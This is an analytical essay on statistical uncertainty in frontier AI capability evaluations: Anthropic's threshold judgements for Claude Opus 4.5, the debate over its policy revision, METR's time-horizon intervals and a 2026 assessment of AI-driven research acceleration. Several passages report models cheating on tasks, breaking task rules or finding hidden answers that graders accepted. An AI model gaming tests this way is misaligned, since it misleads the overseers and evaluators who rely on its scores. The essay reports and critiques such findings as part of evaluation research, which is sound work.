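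SWE-bench Verified is a public collection of real programming problems. "Saturation" here means that a test has become too easy to rule out an ability. The words "just" and "narrowly" show that a score was close, which a bare pass or fail would not. They don't show how far the score might have moved by chance, and Anthropic gives no interval for any of these results in its text. Anthropic did print ± figures for the earlier trial in its report on Opus 4.

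In the virology trial, people with PhD-level expertise had four days to write a laboratory protocol. Those who used Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, which was 1.97 times the score of the group that had only the internet. That puts the internet-only group at about 0.339. If it had scored 0.334, half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2. A small group of experts could easily vary by that much between trials, but the text doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't calculate the likely variation.

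The comparison with Opus 4 shows how much this ratio depends on the score of the group without the model. In an earlier two-day trial, Opus 4's users scored 0.498, which was 1.82 times the internet-only score, so the internet-only group must have scored about 0.27. That group did better when given four days in the later trial, so the ratio rose only slightly even though scores with the model rose a lot. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but a ratio of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in a two-day trial as in a four-day one.

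Crossing the cutoff of 2 would not have established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had registered both cutoffs in advance as signs of growing ability and called them highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. The model was further from the critical-failure cutoff, with 5.8 failures against 4.5.

Anthropic's overall wording on weapons was less consistent. In the chapter on these tests, it judged that current models were "significantly far away" from the threshold for helping a state programme. In the summary of its decision, it called the case for ruling out this threshold "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". Both passages describe the same evidence, but someone who read only the chapter would probably be more reassured than someone who read only the summary.

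The score of 0.604 raises a different problem. Anthropic set this cutoff conservatively and meant it only to rule out the researcher threshold. If it really was conservative, 0.604 should be almost as reassuring as 0.596. Treating 0.596 as strong evidence and 0.604 as none would be the same mistake as believing a study at p = 0.049 and dismissing one at p = 0.051.

Anthropic avoided that mistake. It judged that Opus 4.5 was below the researcher threshold partly because the model had "just barely reached" the cutoffs instead of greatly exceeding them. That fairly describes the score of 0.604, but not every result in the first set of research tasks. In one, the model made the training of a small language model 16.5 times faster, against a cutoff of 4. In another, its best attempt made a piece of low-level code 252 times faster, against a cutoff of 100.

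In a third task, whether the model crossed the cutoff of 0.9 depended on how Anthropic summarised repeated attempts. The model's best score was 0.975, and its average was below the cutoff. Anthropic counted the cutoff as crossed, which is the cautious choice when one success is enough to cause harm. But a reader who sees only "crossed" can't tell whether the model usually succeeds or succeeded only once.

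### An interval for 21 out of 45

For the software problems, a reader can work out an interval from the published numbers. The simple method used earlier gave 32% to 61%. The **Wilson interval** is more reliable for small samples. It contains every true pass rate for which a result of 21 out of 45 would be within 1.96 standard errors of what one would expect. If p is the observed rate, n the number of problems and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

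(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 21/45, or 0.467. The midpoint of the interval is (0.467 + 0.043) / 1.085, which is about 0.47. The distance from the midpoint to each end is 1.96 × √(0.00553 + 0.00047) / 1.085, which is about 0.14, so the interval runs from about 33% to 61%.

The 50% cutoff is near the middle of this range. A model whose true pass rate was exactly 50% would solve 21 or fewer of the 45 problems about 38% of the time. This result is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was below the cutoff, and solving 24 would have been equally weak evidence that it was above.

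This calculation assumes that the 45 problems are a random sample of the work that matters, but they all come from Python projects in one public collection, and Anthropic's checkpoint covers a wider range of programming work. A model could do better or worse on that wider range, and no formula based on the 45 problems can show which.

The uncertainty would be smaller for a claim about only these particular problems. Anthropic defined its cutoff as an average over ten trials, which would have a run-to-run standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points. The error would probably be much smaller, because a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never. A score of 47% would then be reasonable evidence that the pass rate on this set is below 50%. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it got a whole number of solved problems from ten trials.

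The interval also leaves out elicitation. Better tools might raise the score by more than the interval's width. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that on the task of speeding up low-level code, the model performed over twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set.

Other errors can push a score up. Opus 4.5 was trained on public web pages, so it may have seen the solutions to some of the public programming problems. For many tests, Anthropic reported the best score from several versions of a model, which favours lucky versions. In two variants of the low-level code task, prompts that urged the model to keep improving its work often led it to break the rules, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic stopped treating those variants as reliable.

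An honest display would therefore need to show more than the interval from 33% to 61%. Fading the interval's ends might discourage readers from treating 50% as a sharp boundary, but the interval would still show only the uncertainty that comes from having 45 problems. Readers who mistook this for all the uncertainty might trust the result too much.

### Asking the staff

With the automated tests close to their limits, Anthropic turned to 18 of its own technical staff, mainly from the 30 who used its programming tool, Claude Code, the most. Each spent over two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. They then estimated how much more productive it made them and said whether it could completely automate the work of a junior researcher.

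To rule out the researcher threshold, Anthropic required that fewer than half of the participants believe the model could do the whole job, and that the median estimate of the productivity boost be less than threefold. The results met both conditions. None of the 18 participants thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two, with significant reservations, called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or double the productivity.

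The average estimate was a 220% improvement, or 3.2 times the productivity, so a rule based on the average would have put the model over the line. A few very high estimates probably pulled the average above the median. Using the median is a sensible way to limit their influence, but that choice decides the verdict. Asking people how productive a tool makes them is also an imprecise way to measure its effect, and the employees had a stake in the company's product.

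Anthropic also justified its judgement by saying that the tests covered short, well-defined tasks, whereas a junior researcher has to work coherently for weeks, investigate problems and collaborate with others. Anthropic expected the model to fail at much of this, and staff found that the model lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal. Anthropic added that a model with very effective supporting software might not be far from the threshold.

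Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought this evidence was weak but agreed with the conclusions. Greenblatt considered Opus 4.5 very likely to be below the thresholds for research and weapons, but would have been much less sure from Anthropic's report alone. Greenblatt also relied on other information, such as METR's measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and on an assumption that the model was not a huge advance over earlier ones.

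One of Greenblatt's main objections was to the majority rule in the survey. If a quarter of the staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, but the rule would still count the threshold as ruled out on that question. With 18 participants, even eight yes answers would have led to the same result.

A hypothetical example shows how weak the rule is. Suppose a model can do the job, but a two-hour trial convinces each person of this only 40% of the time. If 18 people judge independently, fewer than nine will say yes in about 74% of such surveys, so a dangerous model would usually meet this condition. The chance that nobody would say yes is about one in 10,000.

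None of the 18 participants answered yes, which was therefore much stronger evidence than Anthropic's rule required. This helps explain how someone could reject the rule but accept the verdict. But the evidence is weaker than one in 10,000 suggests, because the participants weren't independent. They worked at the same company and had the same short time with the model. If two hours is too little to reveal whether a model can work for weeks, it is too little for all of them. Greenblatt wanted participants to have more than a week or two with the model, and wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions.

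Greenblatt made similar criticisms of the other tests. The biology judgement seemed to rest mostly on a written trial whose result was extremely close to its cutoff, so Greenblatt thought it needed outside review. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyber attacks, citing uncertainty about how much damage an attack could do. Greenblatt also recommended research tasks that would take a person a week or two, and said it would be reasonable for Anthropic to admit that good evaluation was too hard and offer its best guess. Greenblatt thought other companies' evaluations were mostly worse.

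### Why a close result led to new safeguards only once

Anthropic responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Opus 4.5, although the same policy applied to both. The policy required Anthropic to show that a model with ASL-3 safeguards was sufficiently far from the next thresholds, just as it had required for the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic can defend treating the models differently because it had arguments beyond the test scores that Opus 4.5 was below the researcher threshold. But the consequences of failing to rule out a threshold also differed between the two models.

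The consequences of crossing the researcher threshold would have been mild. Anthropic required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written argument that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic believed it could make this argument for Opus 4.5. It also promised to publish such an argument for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it could comply "without making difficult calls about edge cases". This is a practical way to handle an uncertain threshold, because misjudging which side a model is on matters little if the same safeguard applies on both sides.

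Anthropic had no such option for the weapons threshold, which it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards that it had not yet defined. A ratio of 2.03 in the virology trial wouldn't have triggered those safeguards automatically, but it would have made ruling out the threshold even harder to justify.

Opus 4.6, the next release, again roughly reached the cutoffs for research tasks, and Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could fully automate an entry-level job, though some thought it would already be close with powerful enough supporting software.

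### Version 3.0: thresholds more ambiguous than expected

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, writing that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had approached some thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models did well on most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

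More precise scores would not resolve this kind of ambiguity, because Anthropic was unsure what even a very precise score would mean for the danger outside the test. An interval shows only how uncertain the score itself is. The company had responded by applying safeguards early, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements at the higher levels that a single company would find very hard to meet. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. In place of its earlier commitments, it promised public safety goals and a report on its models'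 risks every three to six months.

The new policy still has capability thresholds, including one for research based on how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic later revised that threshold. But the company no longer gives details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This avoids false precision but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has crossed one when Anthropic believes it hasn't.

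In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the change. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on this version at Anthropic, but wrote in a personal capacity. Karnofsky argued that the original plan had wrongly imagined a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to avoid causing serious danger, but late enough for its evidence to persuade the rest of the world. In practice there was a wide "grey zone" in which a company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high nine months after it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. A company that paused alone in that zone might look alarmist while its competitors carried on.

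Karnofsky also said the old thresholds put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the people judging the results to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Declaring that a model had crossed the weapons threshold, or the higher of the two research thresholds, could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but expected the company to find it easier to be honest about risk once the consequences were less severe.

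This pressure differs from the cliff effect, in which the line influences how strong readers think the evidence is. The people Karnofsky described had reason to let the consequences of crossing the line influence which side they thought a model was on. A large change in required action at the line could therefore distort beliefs even among people who understand intervals perfectly, and a better display would do little to prevent that. The evidence is one insider's account, written to defend a policy change, though it also reflects badly on the insider's own company.

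Critics answered that the consequences were meant to be severe. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considered the change a broken promise, but had long predicted that Anthropic would change its strictest security requirements before it had to meet them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the old policy had clearly stated when the company would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. Habryka rejected the distinction, arguing that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

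Karnofsky denied that Anthropic could revise its policy at will, since this revision had taken about a year of effort. Karnofsky had also long written that such policies could include exceptions for when competitors did not follow them. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent about this, and said the complaint was about what other employees had said.

Habryka also argued that much of the AI safety field had worked on rules that would take effect when evaluations showed a certain danger, but that no evaluation had proved clear enough to support one. Habryka preferred measures that don't depend on measuring capability, such as halting the building of data centres or making developers liable for harm. A regulator can see whether someone is building a data centre without interpreting a score of 47%. Karnofsky replied that governments had been even less willing to slow AI directly, and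 that testing for dangerous abilities and adding suitable safeguards had already changed how companies behave.

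## METR's time horizons: published intervals and how they were read

Anthropic gave no intervals for the scores that put Claude Opus 4.5 so close to its cutoffs. METR, which tests models from several companies, publishes a 95% interval with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. Some of those intervals are very wide. People often share and argue about METR's chart, so many readers who could have looked at the intervals have commented on it.

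A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this describes how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

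### Fitting the curve

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a second and the longest just under 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled people to attempt them and averaged the successful times. For others, including many of the longest, it relies on estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

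p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

The curve combines results from tasks of every length, but a few tasks can still move it a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down.

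### Where the interval comes from

To calculate an interval, METR randomly resamples families of similar tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the curve again to the new sample and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons and mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

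| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 5.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is the widest, even though METR had by then raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because the model solved too many of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. With so few failures on long tasks, the data only loosely constrain the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. The upper end of 66 hours is over twice the length of any task in the set, so it is an extrapolation.

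Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the model it uses to estimate time horizons, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The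 Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Uncertainty outside the interval

METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact, although they are quite noisy. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempt times were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty made the intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling rate hardly changed.

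The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate, sometimes in odd ways. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this assumed better performance than the model achieved, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length. METR also found that leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The published interval is wide enough to contain the results of most reasonable changes of this kind.

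Testers must also decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats, for example by finding the hidden answers. METR marked 14 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts as failures for cheating, which lowered its estimated horizon by about an hour and cut the upper end of its interval from 10 hours to 6. By June 2026, METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools, and found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

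None of this covers the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work, which may be much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's data on work inside the company with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using another index of capability. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data.

### How people read the chart

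METR's main chart displays the intervals, and one commenter on *How to game the METR plot* thought it unfair to blame METR for readers who ignored them. But Lee had to hover over the point for Opus 4.6 to find that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and critics complained that the top of the chart cut the interval off. Many people never see the interactive version. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of the chart, which readers can't hover over to find the exact interval.

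Thomas Kwa, one of the original time horizon paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 because many people were overstating the precision of the estimates. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Kwa considered the long-run trend the most important result, because it depends on many models over several years and barely changes if the estimate for any one of them is wrong. Kwa saw little sense in caring whether a new model was just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

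That last remark suggests that a cliff effect might appear on this chart at the previous record or the trend line. The chart has no official cutoff, but readers may react strongly when a point lands above either. Apart from that, the mistake Kwa described is closer to the neglect of interval width that Vivalt and Coville looked for among officials.

Some public reactions fit Kwa's description. After METR published the result for Opus 4.6, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story carried by Coast FM, reported that the mood had gone "from feverish to panicked" because the trend seemed to be speeding up. Further down, it quoted Becker's worries about the very wide interval and added that progress could just as easily be slowing. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) argued that a metric loses precision when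 it becomes a meme, but introduced the Opus 4.6 result as "more than 14 hours", without an interval.

Someone alarmed by a single point may still have noticed the interval, though. Sky News also quoted a METR researcher who, after the chart came out, told old college friends to expect chaos on an unprecedented scale. That researcher presumably knew how uncertain the estimate was and had other reasons for concern.

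A conclusion drawn from a single number can also turn out to be sound. In a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 25 minutes. Without mentioning an interval, the commenter called this strong evidence against a forecast that the figure would reach four hours by the end of the year. Three months later, METR put the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes, still far below four hours.

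Cotra, who works at METR, used more of the evidence. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra quoted the full interval for Opus 4.6 and did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still raised the forecast to over 100 hours because of the 14 long tasks the model had solved and other examples of AI agents completing very large software projects. Readers can reasonably change their opinion despite a wide interval when there is other evidence.

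When Claude Mythos Preview appeared on METR's time-horizon chart in May 2026, social media was "overwhelmed with panic", Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, replied mainly that succeeding half the time is a low standard. That objection would be just as strong however precisely METR measured the 50% horizon.

Accounts of the November update came closer to disagreeing about a cutoff. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Faisal headed an article with the statement that "no model cleared the bar" on judgment-heavy work. Both accounts are second-hand, and they may refer to different bars. But if they describe the same result, a grade meant to convey closeness was reported as a plain failure.

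All these examples come from people who chose to comment in public, and there is no comparison group of similar readers who saw the chart without intervals. The examples show that publishing an interval doesn't ensure that people will use it, but not whether the intervals made readers more cautious, or how common either response was among the many people who saw the chart and wrote nothing.

### When overlapping intervals mislead

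Other readers noticed the intervals and concluded that the chart showed very little. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* cited the range for Opus 4.5 and wrote that there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions. Others pointed out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, although Sonnet was obviously more capable. They took this as a sign that METR's test couldn't be used to distinguish the two.

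This goes too far, because METR tests every model on largely the same tasks. Suppose METR resamples its tasks three times. Model A's horizon comes out at two, four and eight hours, and Model B's at three, six and twelve. The two ranges overlap for most of their length, but B's horizon is one and a half times A's in every sample. Drawing easier or harder tasks shifts both estimates in the same direction, so much of the uncertainty disappears when the models are compared.

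METR calculates each model's interval separately, so readers can't see this from the chart. An interval for the ratio between two models' horizons would show it directly, though it's less clear how much that would help. Kwa thought the errors in such comparisons were only "a bit smaller", whereas another METR employee, replying to critics, said that differences between models were generally significant. Both could be right if one was thinking of small improvements and the other of large ones.

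### A risk assessment with no danger line

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used time horizons to judge danger but did not say how long a horizon would be dangerous. It was worried about models that could make AI researchers over ten times faster, or that could survive and acquire resources outside human control. It asked whether OpenAI's models might gain either ability in the six months after the report.

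METR resampled its data to get a range of possible horizons and growth rates, and allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model 60 days before release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other projection methods would give horizons below 20 hours, a level it called "still below" what a model would need to pose catastrophic risks by these routes.

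Because METR used the top of the range, a noisier test would have made it harder to conclude that the risk was low. Noise doesn't have this effect when a cutoff applies only to a model's score, as with the 50% pass rate on Anthropic's 45 software problems.

METR also tried counting the cheating attempts as successes and removing seven faulty tasks. The resulting horizon was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR said "still seems far from concerning". That may be fair for the model as it was, but the report was about the next six months. METR's main projection ended at 2.3 times the top of the model's current interval. Multiplying 17.4 hours by 2.3 gives about 40 hours, twice the 20 that METR had considered low-risk. This calculation is rough, and METR had good reason to prefer its main estimate because it judged the cheating to be unambiguous. But readers can't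 tell how much 40 hours would matter, since METR didn't say at what point above 20 hours it would become concerned.

A month later, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 20 hours 25 minutes. METR hadn't set a time horizon that would count as dangerous. Doing so is difficult partly because, as Kwa explains in his note, METR would need detailed records of how long people spend prompting AI systems, waiting for them and checking their work to convert a time horizon into a research speed-up. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of the speed-up itself at Anthropic.

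## Anthropic's twofold acceleration threshold, August to November 2026

METR's assessment bore directly on Anthropic's current threshold for automated research, which is set at twice the earlier pace of AI progress rather than at a test score. Anthropic's own estimate in the summer of 2026 was so close to double that the company could describe itself as below the threshold in August and above it in November without any dramatic event in between.

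### What counts as twice the pace

The definition comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic put into effect on 8 July 2026. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

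- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate. It compares this with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in the absence of significant AI contributions to the research.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to AI automating research, and not to other factors such as more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

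Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress depends on more than researchers.

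Anthropic had rewritten this definition a week before the date that its August risk report covered, to settle whether progress would count if it held steady or slowed but was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. For example, if new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because a steady trend gives no reason to expect a faster one. The threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize", and it had already revised the definition once, in April.

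Anthropic plans several measures for models that cross the threshold, including ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything, but if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained.

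An outside review of a risk report is compulsory when the report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that a model is below, no outsider is required to check that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review anyway, but it hadn't done so for the August report when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

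### From below the line to over it

Anthropic published the report on 14 August. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, including some unreleased ones that it used internally. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its main products and systems.

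The public version did show that Anthropic had become less confident, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post published the next day, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, and that its best task-based tests had saturated.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the more specific private version of the report put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

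On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a statement closer to the private version.

METR published two documents three days later. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR had read the private version, and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought the models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed what it called an early-warning threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. This review concerned Anthropic's position in July. In the other document, METR estimated the pace of progress in October.

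Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model had not met it. These statements can be consistent. A system card assesses one model, but a rate of progress is measured across a series of models, and the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Still, someone who read only the system card would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the amended prospectus, although the technology could have changed little in a day.

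### How METR measured the acceleration

At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how Anthropic trained them, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have answers that a program or another model can grade. METR was less sure about messier work.

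The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

| What METR took into account | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Uncertainty in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
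| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Rates that wouldn't have surprised the team, on all the evidence | about 1.3 to 3 |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error that might come from imprecise model scores, assuming the main analysis is set up correctly. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, both of which can change the result.

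The assumptions matter because a capability index has no natural unit, so whoever builds it has to decide how much harder one set of problems is than another. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 points at the start of one year, 110 at the end of it and 130 a year later. The yearly gain has gone from 10 points to 20, so the rate of progress has doubled. Now suppose the models solve exactly the same problems, but a different assumption about the hardest ones puts the last model at 122 points. The second gain is then only 12 points, and the rate of progress has risen by a factor of 1.2.

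More testing would narrow the interval but wouldn't show which version is right. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a reader has little reason to prefer 1.9 to several of the other values. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore more informative about what METR knew, although nobody can attach a probability to it. Its lower end makes the biggest difference, because someone who saw only the interval would think an acceleration below 1.5 was unlikely. If the interval were drawn as one of the gradient plots that Helske and colleagues tested, the colour would run out at about 1.3 and wouldn't reach 1.1.

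*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported both the wide range and the drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The lower figure is harder to interpret. If it describes the whole industry's pace, it may partly reflect something other than how fast Anthropic is improving. But the policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose, so the industry's pace may still be relevant.

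Even for the same model, different measures can show different amounts of progress. Mowshowitz noted that an unreleased model in the August report, called Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which would be about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for research and had not tried to give it a wide range of other skills. If so, an index that combines many benchmarks could miss much of the improvement that matters for automated research.

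METR also relied on evidence other than the index. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the conclusion but omits most of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what the evaluators found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

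### Twice as fast as what?

The measured size of an acceleration also depends on the period used for comparison. METR's main comparison starts in March 2024, but METR also wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. The policy's definition of doubling uses the same form of comparison. METR warned that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping with research in 2025, the earlier pace was faster than people alone would have managed, so the comparison understates AI's effect.

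The pace of progress has nearly doubled before, for a reason other than automation. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public version of the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to train models more heavily by rewarding good results. A developer that looked only at the pace might have declared this threshold crossed then. The policy avoids this mistake because its threshold depends on whether automation is plausibly responsible and on how new progress compares with the fastest earlier period.

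METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the new acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus of their own.

This estimate shows that the threshold is ambiguous. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7. Other causes account for the remaining factor of 1.15. This seems to be enough under the policy's second condition, since the doubling only has to be "substantially" due to automation. But the first condition compares progress with "the rate we'd expect", apparently without significant help from AI. If that rate includes the other causes' contribution, progress is only 1.7 times as fast as expected and the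 threshold has not been met.

The stricter reading makes the word "substantially" nearly redundant, so Anthropic may not have intended that reading. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse than the old, but thought it was fine overall. Even if METR had measured a doubling with no uncertainty, two careful readers of the policy could have disagreed about whether it counted.

### "Less than 2" and "about 2"

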